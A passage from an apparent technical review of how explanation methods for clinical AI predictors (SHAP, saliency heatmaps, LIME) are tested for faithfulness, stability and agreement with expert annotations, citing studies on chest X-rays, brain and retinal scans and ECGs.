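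Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0 and a patient with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x gets a contribution of +2. But the output is already at its peak and would fall if x moved either way. Many clinical measurements also have a curved relationship with risk. For example, both high and low potassium are dangerous. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* states that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". That wording is fair when comparing this patient's value with those of the baseline patients, but a surgeon could easily take it to mean that a higher value brings a higher risk.

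Some inputs get large contributions despite having no statistical link to the disease. Statisticians call them suppressor variables, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME, gradients and counterfactuals all give them importance. For example, a blood marker may rise with both infection and dehydration, while a second input measures dehydration alone. A good predictor of infection subtracts the second from the first. In a very dehydrated patient, dehydration gets a large negative contribution, even if it is equally common in people with and without an infection. The contribution accurately reflects how the predictor works, but a doctor who concluded that dehydration protects against infection would be wrong.

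### The impossibility theorems

A clinician who sees that lactate contributed 20 points may want to know how the score would change if lactate were a little higher or lower. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this cannot, in general, be inferred from SHAP values. Its main theorem covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear, where linear means that if a predictor is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the predictor's slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one.

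The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value, with some of the comparison patients outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the predictor comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition, but linear formulas do not.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an explanation like a diagnostic test. The reader sees only the contribution and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with lactate and one that falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the reader's success rates for the two behaviours, each taken for the predictor in the family on which the reader does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that specificity can never exceed 1 − sensitivity, a limit that random guessing also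 reaches.

Two predictors can give an input the same contribution but respond differently when it changes. Suppose predictors A and B use only lactate, both give a score of 50 at a lactate of 4, and both average 30 over the comparison patients. With a single input, the contribution is the score minus the average, so lactate contributes 20 in both. Near 4, however, A's score rises with lactate and B's falls. They also differ further from 4, in a way that keeps their averages equal. The contribution of 20 therefore does not show whether a small increase in lactate would raise or lower the score. The proof shows how to build such a pair for any contribution and any two behaviours.

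The result applies to two common uses of attributions, recourse (working out whether to raise or lower an input to get a better score) and finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that ought not to affect the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues also discuss a study of eligibility rules for cancer drug trials. In it, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, but such values do not, in general, support that conclusion.

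The theorem leaves several options open. If the predictor is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient is always reliable. For larger changes, researchers can skip the attribution and run the predictor again with different values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs they would need to detect that a predictor responds to an input. If the output never changes faster than L times the change in the input, n random runs find a response of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

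1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 92%. The cost climbs steeply when inputs have to vary together, and a ten-pixel watermark would take roughly 20,000 runs. For one lactate value on a sepsis screen, though, rerunning the predictor is cheap and gives a direct answer.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction. It proves that irrelevant inputs can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. Suppose an alert goes off if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and a patient has high lactate and normal blood pressure. The high lactate guarantees the alert, so blood pressure is irrelevant by the paper's definition. If each finding independently occurs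 in half of all patients, SHAP still gives blood pressure −⅛, because normal blood pressure makes an alert less likely when lactate is unknown. That score is a mistake if the clinician wants to know which findings guarantee the alert, but not if the clinician wants to know how each finding changes the chance of an alert, averaged over what else is known.

### Error from random sampling

The exact formula needs an expected score for every possible set of inputs, which means about a million sets for 20 inputs and more than 10²⁴ for 80. KernelSHAP therefore fits its regression to a small random sample of these sets. *SHAP@k* (2023) notes that a small sample is enough in practice, and that confidence intervals can be calculated from the spread of the estimates.

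In the sepsis example, lactate adds 20 points in one order and 34 in the other, a standard deviation of 7 around the true value of 27. An estimate from 10 random orders would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and one from 1,000 orders about 0.2. An error of 2 points would not matter for an input that is far ahead of the rest, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two inputs with true contributions of 8 and 7.5. A nurse who reopened the screen might then see the reasons in a different order, although nothing about the patient had changed.

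Better methods for handling this sampling error already exist. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows how to detect when the estimates have settled and how to attach an uncertainty to each. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents a method that keeps sampling until it can certify the top few inputs at a chosen error rate. The method concentrates on inputs whose ranks are still in doubt, and it takes about as much computation as the standard SHAP software does at its default settings. For tree models, some algorithms calculate interventional Shapley values exactly, as in the surgical study above. The choice of comparison patients is a second source of sampling error. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 comparison patients in their SHAP calculations.

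Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to fix because more computation reduces it, but more computation can't settle whether the scores should be 2 and 0 or 1 and 1.

### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Bilodeau and colleagues' assumption about straight-line pieces fits neural networks better than tree models like Epic's. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also covers trees. It starts with all the predictors of a given type that would give this patient the same score, then keeps only those that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining predictors are less able, as a group, to fit random labels than the original group was. This ability is measured by Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility. If trees can be of any depth, SHAP is not informative, because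 a deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other patients and still produce the same SHAP values for this one.

SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but this is less reassuring for sums of many trees, because a sum of 100 three-level trees can be rewritten as one tree with 300 levels. For a tree that deep, the proof uses at least 2³⁰⁰ data points.

Günther and colleagues consider an objection to their approach: an explanation should account for only one decision. They answer that SHAP itself tests the predictor on inputs far from the patient's, so it is fair to ask what it reveals there. The objection holds for a doctor who only wants to know how the formula divided the score, but one who is using the list to decide whether to trust the score needs to know something about how the predictor behaves.

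Their follow-up, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proposes an explanation card as a remedy. Its example is a doctor using a heart disease predictor for a 43-year-old whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar SHAP values, or that the predictor's score would be higher if the patient were older. Neither has to be true. In one plot, the SHAP value for age rises with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, but the patient's own score falls when only the age is increased. This can happen because the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age. It cannot happen if the predictor simply adds up a separate effect for each input. The proposed card plots the neighbours' SHAP values together with the range of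 score changes the predictor produces. The doctor can use the trend in SHAP values to judge how the score would change only if that range is narrow.

Researchers often average the size of each input's SHAP values over many patients and drop the inputs with low averages. This can fail badly, because an input may have a SHAP value of zero for every real patient even though the predictor depends on it. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that if researchers shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the values, a small average does show that dropping the input would make little difference. The theorem also holds for KernelSHAP, which is useful because Bhattacharjee et al. know of no general bound on how closely KernelSHAP approximates true SHAP values.

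Retraining causes a separate problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when some inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of inputs by overall importance can be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, and one fixed order cannot be right for both. Averaging the importance over 25 or more retrained models gives a stable ranking, but it has to include ties. If a hospital uses only one of those models, the average describes that model less directly.

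Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what a reader can infer from attribution methods that have both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

### From proofs to a particular predictor

A mathematical proof can settle whether an attribution method is enough to support a claim. For example, a positive SHAP value for lactate is not enough to show that a higher lactate would raise the score, and better software will not change that. The claim needs other support, such as evidence that the predictor is close to linear or results from rerunning it with different lactate values.

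A proof of this kind does not show how often the claim is false. The theorems require a method to work for every predictor in a large family, while a hospital has one predictor, trained on real patients. Training may seldom produce the awkward functions used in the proofs. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against the networks' actual responses. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better on images. The tabular datasets covered subjects such as wine, credit and chess, and none of the eight datasets consisted of patient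 records.

A hospital could run a similar check on its own sepsis predictor. It would slightly raise the lactate value in the records of 1,000 recent patients, rerun the predictor and count how often the sign of lactate's SHAP value matched the direction of the change in predicted risk. The result would apply only to that predictor and those patients, and the hospital would have to repeat the check after retraining.

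## Computational tests of faithfulness and stability

Doctors cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, point out that people cannot see a predictor's internal workings, so their judgement can only measure plausibility. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by computer, changing the predictor or its inputs and checking whether the explanation fits what happens. To test stability, they change something that ought to make little difference, such as the random starting point for training, and check whether the explanation stays the same.

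### Randomising the predictor's weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a researcher replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognize pneumonia, and an explanation of its output should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 and found, as Elangovan and Ting recount, that some methods behave like edge detectors, tracing the outlines in a picture regardless of what the network has learned. One was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that suppresses negative gradients. This fault is hard to spot by eye because the outline of a rib or a lung can look like a sensible explanation.

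Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the test on eight saliency methods using two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one with 14,863 for detecting pneumonia. They trained an InceptionV3 network on each collection and made heatmaps for the test images. Then they randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and made new heatmaps after each step. They compared these with the originals using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if, once every layer was random, its heatmaps were less similar to the originals than the heatmaps of two randomly chosen X-rays were to each other.

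Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Integrated gradients and XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, failed on both. Failure is serious because a heatmap that barely depends on the weights cannot show what the network learned. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a method that turned the weights into random blotches would pass without explaining anything, and a method that draws similar heatmaps for every patient has an easier pass mark. Guided backpropagation passed on both collections despite its reputation as an edge detector, so a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

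Arun and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps located disease. They compared each heatmap with an outline or box around the diseased area, using a score that approaches 1 when the heatmap covers that area and nothing else. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for pneumothorax, while a network trained to draw the outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to draw the boxes scored 0.596. The researchers also tried giving every patient the same map, an average of all the outlines or boxes in the development data. This map scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia, and only XRAI did significantly better. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, located pneumonia better when applied to the randomised network than to the trained one.

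These are good reasons not to use a heatmap to find disease, and Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for that job instead. But comparisons with expert outlines, including the later CheXlocalize benchmark, measure plausibility. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax but lies mostly outside the outline. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful heatmap would score poorly.

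### Deleting inputs, inserting them and retraining

In a deletion test, the researcher removes inputs a few at a time, starting with those ranked most important in the explanation, and reruns the predictor after each removal until no inputs are left. If the explanation has found the inputs that matter, performance should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve of performance against inputs removed. Removing inputs in random order provides a comparison. An insertion test starts with a blank record or image and adds the top-ranked inputs first, so performance should rise quickly.

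As with SHAP, the difficulty is that "removing" an input means replacing it with something else, such as zero or an average. A brain scan with black holes in it looks like nothing the network saw in training, so the output may change because the image is strange and not because useful information has gone. A hole with sharp edges might even look like a lesion. Tables of measurements have the same problem, since no living patient has a lactate of zero. Results can also depend heavily on the procedure. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compared attribution methods by insertion and deletion, but the two tests gave contradictory results, and the paper proposes a new metric instead.

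Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called Remove and Retrain, summarised in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The researcher deletes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest throughout the data, trains a new predictor on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new predictor has trained on images with missing parts, such images are no longer unlike its training data. The explanation method passes if deleting its top-ranked inputs reduces accuracy more than deleting random ones. Elangovan and Ting report that many popular methods did no better than random.

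Remove and Retrain, though, tests a new predictor rather than the one the hospital uses. It can also fail a correct explanation. Suppose a predictor uses one of two identical temperature fields and the explanation correctly ranks that field first. After the researcher deletes it, the retrained predictor uses the copy and loses no accuracy. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor may also have no way of retraining it with lactate removed. Krishna and colleagues note that people often use post hoc explanations precisely because they have no access to the underlying model.

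### Sixteen heatmap methods on brain and knee scans

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022), the broadest of the earlier medical evaluations, includes several of these tests. It sets out five criteria for explanations in clinical use, based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. Clinicians should be able to understand the explanation without technical training, and it should suit the way they make decisions. It should be faithful to the predictor. Its plausibility should help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones, and it should be generated quickly enough to use.

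Jin and colleagues applied the criteria to 16 heatmap methods on a brain task, grading tumours called gliomas from four types of MRI scan. They also tested 12 of the methods on a knee task, detecting a torn meniscus from three types of scan. They measured faithfulness in three ways:

- Deletion: how much smaller the area under the curve was than with random deletion. Zero means no better than random.
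- Scan ranking: whether the heatmaps ranked the types of scan in the same order as their actual contribution to the predictor's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- Known answer: artificial brain scans in which the tumour's shape on one type of scan, T1C, always gave away the grade. When the shape on another type of scan conflicted with it, the network followed T1C at least 99% of the time. The score is the share of the T1C heatmap that fell on the tumour.

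The table gives the average results for five of the methods.

| Method | Deletion, brain | Deletion, knee | Scan ranking, brain | Scan ranking, knee | Known answer, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.57 | −0.44 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.72 | −0.43 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
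| Gradient | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.49 | −0.52 | 0.19 |

On the brain task, many of the methods easily beat random deletion, but none did on the knee task. A method's rank on one task did not predict its rank on the other. Results also differed between tests on the same task. SmoothGrad had the best scan ranking on the brain task and did well on deletion, but only 3% of its T1C heatmap fell on the tumour in the artificial scans. Across all the methods, rank on the artificial scans was not significantly related to rank on either of the other tests. Only guided backpropagation did well on all three brain tests, but that may just be because it acts like an edge detector and a tumour with a clear outline is easy to detect.

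The knee results are weaker evidence against the heatmaps than they seem. For one of the knee networks, the average AUROC over the whole deletion process was 0.70 when deletion followed LIME's ranking and 0.75 when it was random. The knee networks' AUROC on intact test scans averaged 0.79. Performance evidently fell little until most of the image was gone, regardless of which parts were deleted first, so the test was unlikely to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

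Jin and colleagues then checked whether heatmaps looked more plausible when the predictor was right. For occlusion, a method that covers patches of the image in turn and records how the output changes, the median agreement with doctors' tumour outlines was 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones. The ranges overlapped so much that a doctor could not have relied on an odd-looking heatmap to catch a mistake. On the knee task, the median was 0.20 for both correct and wrong predictions. Generating a heatmap took from under a second with Grad-CAM to more than half an hour with one Shapley method. The researchers judged the heatmaps easy to understand and partly relevant to clinical decisions, but concluded that none of the methods was adequate for clinical use.

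### Repeating the run and retraining the predictor

The simplest stability test is to run the explanation software twice on the same patient with the same predictor and compare the results. Basic gradient maps always pass because their calculation has no random step. LIME and Kernel SHAP can fail if they draw too few random samples. A pass shows that they drew enough samples, but their explanations may still be wrong.

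Researchers can also make small changes to the input, such as adding faint noise to an image. The results need careful interpretation because the noise may change what the predictor computes, and a faithful explanation should then change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), which compares eight attribution methods on chest X-rays and two general image collections, argues that earlier robustness metrics bias the comparison. The researchers had to reduce the default number of samples for one of those metrics because it did not finish within hours. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, notes that a routine step in data preparation, removing the skull from a brain scan, often alters the explanation. Of the 75 studies it covers, 62 did not evaluate robustness.

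A retraining test is more demanding. Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 twice from different random starting points and compared the two networks' heatmaps for the same X-rays. On pneumothorax, the average similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98, but this is a high standard for comparison because both had learned to reproduce the same outlines. On pneumonia, the average similarity ranged from 0.27 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the networks trained to draw boxes. Similarity was usually lower when they compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet121, a different type of network.

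A low score in this test is ambiguous, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the image. Even so, a hospital needs to know that a software update could change the explanations on the screen while the network's scores stay much the same. A high score is also ambiguous, since a heatmap that depends little on the network's weights can be stable without reflecting what the network relies on. XRAI was the most stable method under retraining, but it failed the weight randomisation test on both collections.

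Some studies have found better stability. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* reports that a method called NormGrad located its targets about equally well across retrained models, with mean scores differing by 0.001 on one dataset and 0.005 on another. However, individual heatmaps can change even when the average score does not. The neuroimaging review describes three studies that trained the same type of network on different sources of data and concluded that explanations were stable across groups of patients. In one, the correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.59, so the maps could still differ substantially.

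### Disagreement between methods

Another check, which leaves the predictor unchanged, is to explain the same prediction with several methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. Interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, so the researchers built measures for each. Suppose LIME's top three inputs for a sepsis score are lactate, temperature and blood pressure, while SHAP's are lactate, blood pressure and age. The lists share two of their three inputs, so the feature agreement is 2/3. Only lactate holds the same position in both, so the rank agreement is 1/3.

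The researchers compared six methods on predictors of reoffending, credit risk, news topics and the contents of photographs, none of them medical. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple people, meaning that one method tended to rank low the inputs that the other ranked high. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image regions very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost unrelated (0.001). Too little sampling is unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

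Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that an explanation is right. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, for example, but SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, so it is hardly an independent check. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it is hard to know what to do next. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and researchers. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

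### Faithfulness in different groups of patients

An explanation model can match the predictor well on average but badly for some patients. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model fitted to a predictor's outputs across a whole dataset. For each group, they usually calculated the share of people for whom the explanation model gave the same yes-or-no answer as the predictor.

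One of the four datasets covered 21,139 intensive care patients and was used to train models that predicted death. How well the explanations matched these models mostly differed little between men and women. The gap was 1.4 percentage points for LIME with a neural network. It was larger for a small decision tree fitted to a logistic regression model. The AUROC for how well the tree reproduced the model's predictions differed by 8.1 points between men and women, while the model's own performance differed by only 3.6. The largest gaps were outside medicine. For a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's match for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

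Such gaps can mislead anyone who uses an explanation model to check a predictor for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the explanation model misstates the difference between two groups by the difference between its average errors for them. Suppose a predictor flags 30% of women and 20% of men, but the explanation model flags 25% of women and 24% of men. Its average errors are −5 and +4 points, which differ by 9, so it shows a gap of 1 point instead of 10.

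SHAP's gaps were zero in the main tests only because its contributions always add up to the score, so comparing outputs cannot show whether SHAP divided the score correctly. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer inputs, as a short bedside list would.

Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's simple models got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but balancing the groups in the training data for the decision trees mostly did not help. More recently, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that equal attributions across groups are necessary but not sufficient, because every group should also be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it.

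### Validating the metrics

Researchers have only recently begun to check systematically whether the scores from these tests measure the quality of medical explanations. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tested seven metrics, using eight attribution methods and several types of network. It used brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers compared each metric with three kinds of clinical evidence: a statistical map of local differences in brain tissue, known associations with the volumes of brain regions, and assessments by radiologists. Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with any of this evidence. Metrics also often reflected the type of network more than the quality of the explanation.

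The only metric that did well throughout was the stability of explanations across networks trained from different random starting points. This is useful because the metric needs no expert outlines. But the clinical evidence it agreed with concerns plausibility, which is different from faithfulness. If a network relied on a scanner artefact, a faithful explanation would point to the artefact and disagree with the radiologists. XRAI's results in Arun and colleagues' study also show that a method can be stable under retraining without depending much on the network's weights. Developers who screen methods for retraining stability should therefore also run the weight randomisation test.

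The choice of method or metric can reverse a conclusion. In Elangovan and Ting's comparison of early and late heatmaps, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swapped first and second place when the heatmap method changed, while ResNet50V2 came last either way. DenseNet201's overlap barely changed, from 0.70 with LayerCAM to 0.69 with Grad-CAM++. Choosing it for its steadier heatmaps would mean a considerable loss of accuracy, because it scored 93.6% and the other two scored 97.3%. Elangovan and Ting nevertheless recommend networks like it where explanations are critical, on the grounds that the three predict equally well.

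The ranking of the networks also changes with the stability metric, a second reversal that receives less attention in the paper. Overlap treats every pixel above a fixed brightness as equally important. Elangovan and Ting also calculated the correlation between the early and late heatmaps, which accounts for how bright each pixel is. By correlation, ResNet50V2 was the most stable network with both methods, at 0.40 and 0.51. InceptionV3 was the least stable with LayerCAM, at 0.22, although it had the highest overlap on the same heatmaps. Anyone claiming that explanations are stable therefore has to name both the metric and the explanation method.

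Larger comparisons have also had trouble with inconsistent metrics. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC, a 2024 benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics in which conflicts between metrics made the rankings unreliable. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) covers ten medical image collections. It leaves out two chest X-ray collections, one because it had too few examples of some conditions for a sound evaluation and the other because the metrics varied too much. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review, recommends using several complementary measures because no single one is enough. Using several helps only if researchers decide beforehand how to handle conflicts between them and what score counts as a pass.

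One way to validate a metric is to try it on explanations of known quality. A randomly shuffled heatmap should score badly, and a correct explanation of a network with known reasoning should score well. Jin and colleagues did something similar with random deletions and artificial scans, but their tests still ranked the methods differently.

### Explanations that predict the output

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose a test with a clearer right answer. They treat a heatmap as a measurement, not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a description in words of what the predictor does that should let someone predict its output for cases they have not seen. That person's predictions can then be checked against the real output.

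Researchers tested an explanation of a model that predicts survival in patients with colorectal cancer. The model gives a risk score to small patches of tumour tissue on a microscope slide, and a higher score means a worse outlook. Earlier analyses suggested that the score rises with aggressive tumour tissue and invasion into fat, and falls with well-organised tissue and immune cells. To test each claim, the researchers moved a window across a slide so that it gradually took in the relevant feature, and tracked the score. The score rose as fat cells appeared among the tumour cells, which fit the explanation, but it also rose when healthy glands came into view, which contradicted it. Immune cells raised the score in one example but coincided with low scores in many other places. Every window contained real tissue, so this method avoids the unrealistic images of the deletion test, but moving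 a window changes everything at its edges, not just the feature being tested.

For a larger test, Schirris and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. It described each of 132 patches, then used the description and a written explanation to predict whether the risk score would be high or low. To check the test, they included two explanations they knew to be bad. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels gave an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. A simple explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, gave 0.62, and its exact opposite gave 0.38. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the simple explanation reached 0.77 and its opposite fell to 0.11.

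The test could separate good explanations from absurd ones, but not two plausible ones from each other. The detailed explanation from the earlier analyses also scored 0.62 on all the patches and 0.79 on the extreme ones, even though the moving window had contradicted parts of it. The researchers chose the patches by hand, and some errors may have come from GPT-4o misreading the tissue rather than from the explanations. Even accurate predictions would not fully establish that an explanation is faithful. In Rudin's example, a race-based explanation of a model that predicts reoffending could forecast many of the model's outputs, although the model never used race.

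## Comparisons with expert annotations and medical knowledge

Researchers often compare a heatmap with a doctor's outline of the disease. For other kinds of data, they may use a clinical guideline or a clinician's opinion. These comparisons measure plausibility. Doctors find them easy to understand, but the scores depend on both the predictor and the explanation model, so a bad score does not show which is at fault.

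### Scoring a heatmap against an outline

A heatmap gives every pixel a brightness, while an outline only divides the image into inside and outside. To compare the two, the software applies a brightness cut-off and treats everything above it as the highlighted area. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that Elangovan and Ting used, here applied to the outline and the highlighted area.

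Suppose a tumour's outline is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the highlighted area is a square of 20 by 20 pixels with the same centre. They share 100 pixels and cover 400 between them, so the IoU is 0.25. If the highlighted area is instead the same size as the tumour but shifted 6 pixels to the right, they share 40 pixels and cover 160 between them, so the IoU is again 0.25. The first heatmap shows the whole tumour with a wide margin, while the second misses most of it.

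Another measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the outline. If both heatmaps above are brightest at their centres, the first is a hit and the second is a narrow miss. The hit rate ignores the rest of the heatmap, so a heatmap that peaks inside the tumour but also covers half the chest still counts as a hit.

Both scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline, because two radiologists who outline the same hazy patch will draw different lines. The CheXlocalize benchmark, published in 2022, measured this disagreement. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays, and three others outlined the same findings independently. The researchers then scored the second group's outlines and the heatmaps against the reference. They tested seven heatmap methods and three types of network. DenseNet121 with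 Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer, generally did best.

On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. Results varied widely by finding. Its IoU was 76% lower for lung lesions but 128% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. By IoU, it did significantly worse than the radiologists on five findings and significantly better on two. By hit rate, it did worse on seven and better on none.

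The heatmaps sometimes matched the expert annotations poorly even when the network's AUROC was high. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the AUROC was 0.969, but the IoU was 0.16 and the brightest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Heatmaps also matched poorly when the abnormality was small, long or irregular. Grad-CAM's maps were often too large and tended to merge separate patches into one. The match was better when the network was more confident, but the correlation across all ten findings was weak (0.29).

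Other studies report much closer agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM reached an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 CT images. The few lesions it missed or barely highlighted were mostly under 3 mm across or faint. This study and CheXlocalize used different scans and diseases, so the gap between their results does not show that one network reasons better than the other.

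### Retinal images and features that experts did not mark

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, compared 14 heatmap methods with specialists' outlines for two eye diseases. For diabetic retinopathy, specialists had outlined lesions such as small haemorrhages on 81 photographs of the retina. For wet age-related macular degeneration, they had outlined leaked fluid on 52 cross-sectional scans. The researchers scored the heatmaps with Dice loss, a relative of IoU that also accounts for brightness, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. They adjusted the display of each method's heatmaps to get the best match, so the results favour every method.

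The match with expert annotations depended on the method, the type of network and the combination of the two. For diabetic retinopathy, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad tied for the best score, but guided backpropagation almost always highlighted lesions, while SmoothGrad often highlighted blood vessels. Ayhan and colleagues recommend guided backpropagation as a starting point because it did consistently well with two types of network, though it lost its clear advantage with a third, EfficientNet. As with Jin and colleagues' brain scans, it may also have done well just because it traces edges.

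In the study's most informative test, Ayhan and colleagues replaced small patches of each image with noise, using the heatmaps to choose the order in one version and the doctors' outlines in the other. On the macular degeneration scans, the network's disease score initially fell at a similar rate in both versions. Once the noise had covered the main areas of fluid, the doctors' outlines gave no further guidance and the order became essentially random, but the heatmaps still identified patches whose removal lowered the score.

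The networks were therefore also using something outside the outlines, and the heatmaps suggested it was the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. The doctors had not marked the fovea because they don't normally use it to judge whether the disease is active. But the disease can change the fovea's shape, so the networks may have learned a real sign. Even so, an overlap score would count a highlighted fovea as a mistake.

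### Heart tracings and diagnostic guidelines

Guidelines for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG) specify which part of each heartbeat matters for a given diagnosis, so researchers can use them as a reference without asking doctors to mark every recording. Each heartbeat appears as a tall spike, the QRS complex, with flatter stretches on either side. Doctors look for ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, in the ST segment just after the spike. They look for atrioventricular block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, in the PR interval before the spike. For left and right bundle branch block, they look at the shape of the spike.

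In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of these four conditions and applied 13 gradient-based explanation methods to cases the networks had correctly detected. They added up the results over many heartbeats and calculated the share of each method's positive attribution that fell in the guideline's region. The table gives this share for four of the methods and for random attribution.

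| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| LRP with SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Random | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |

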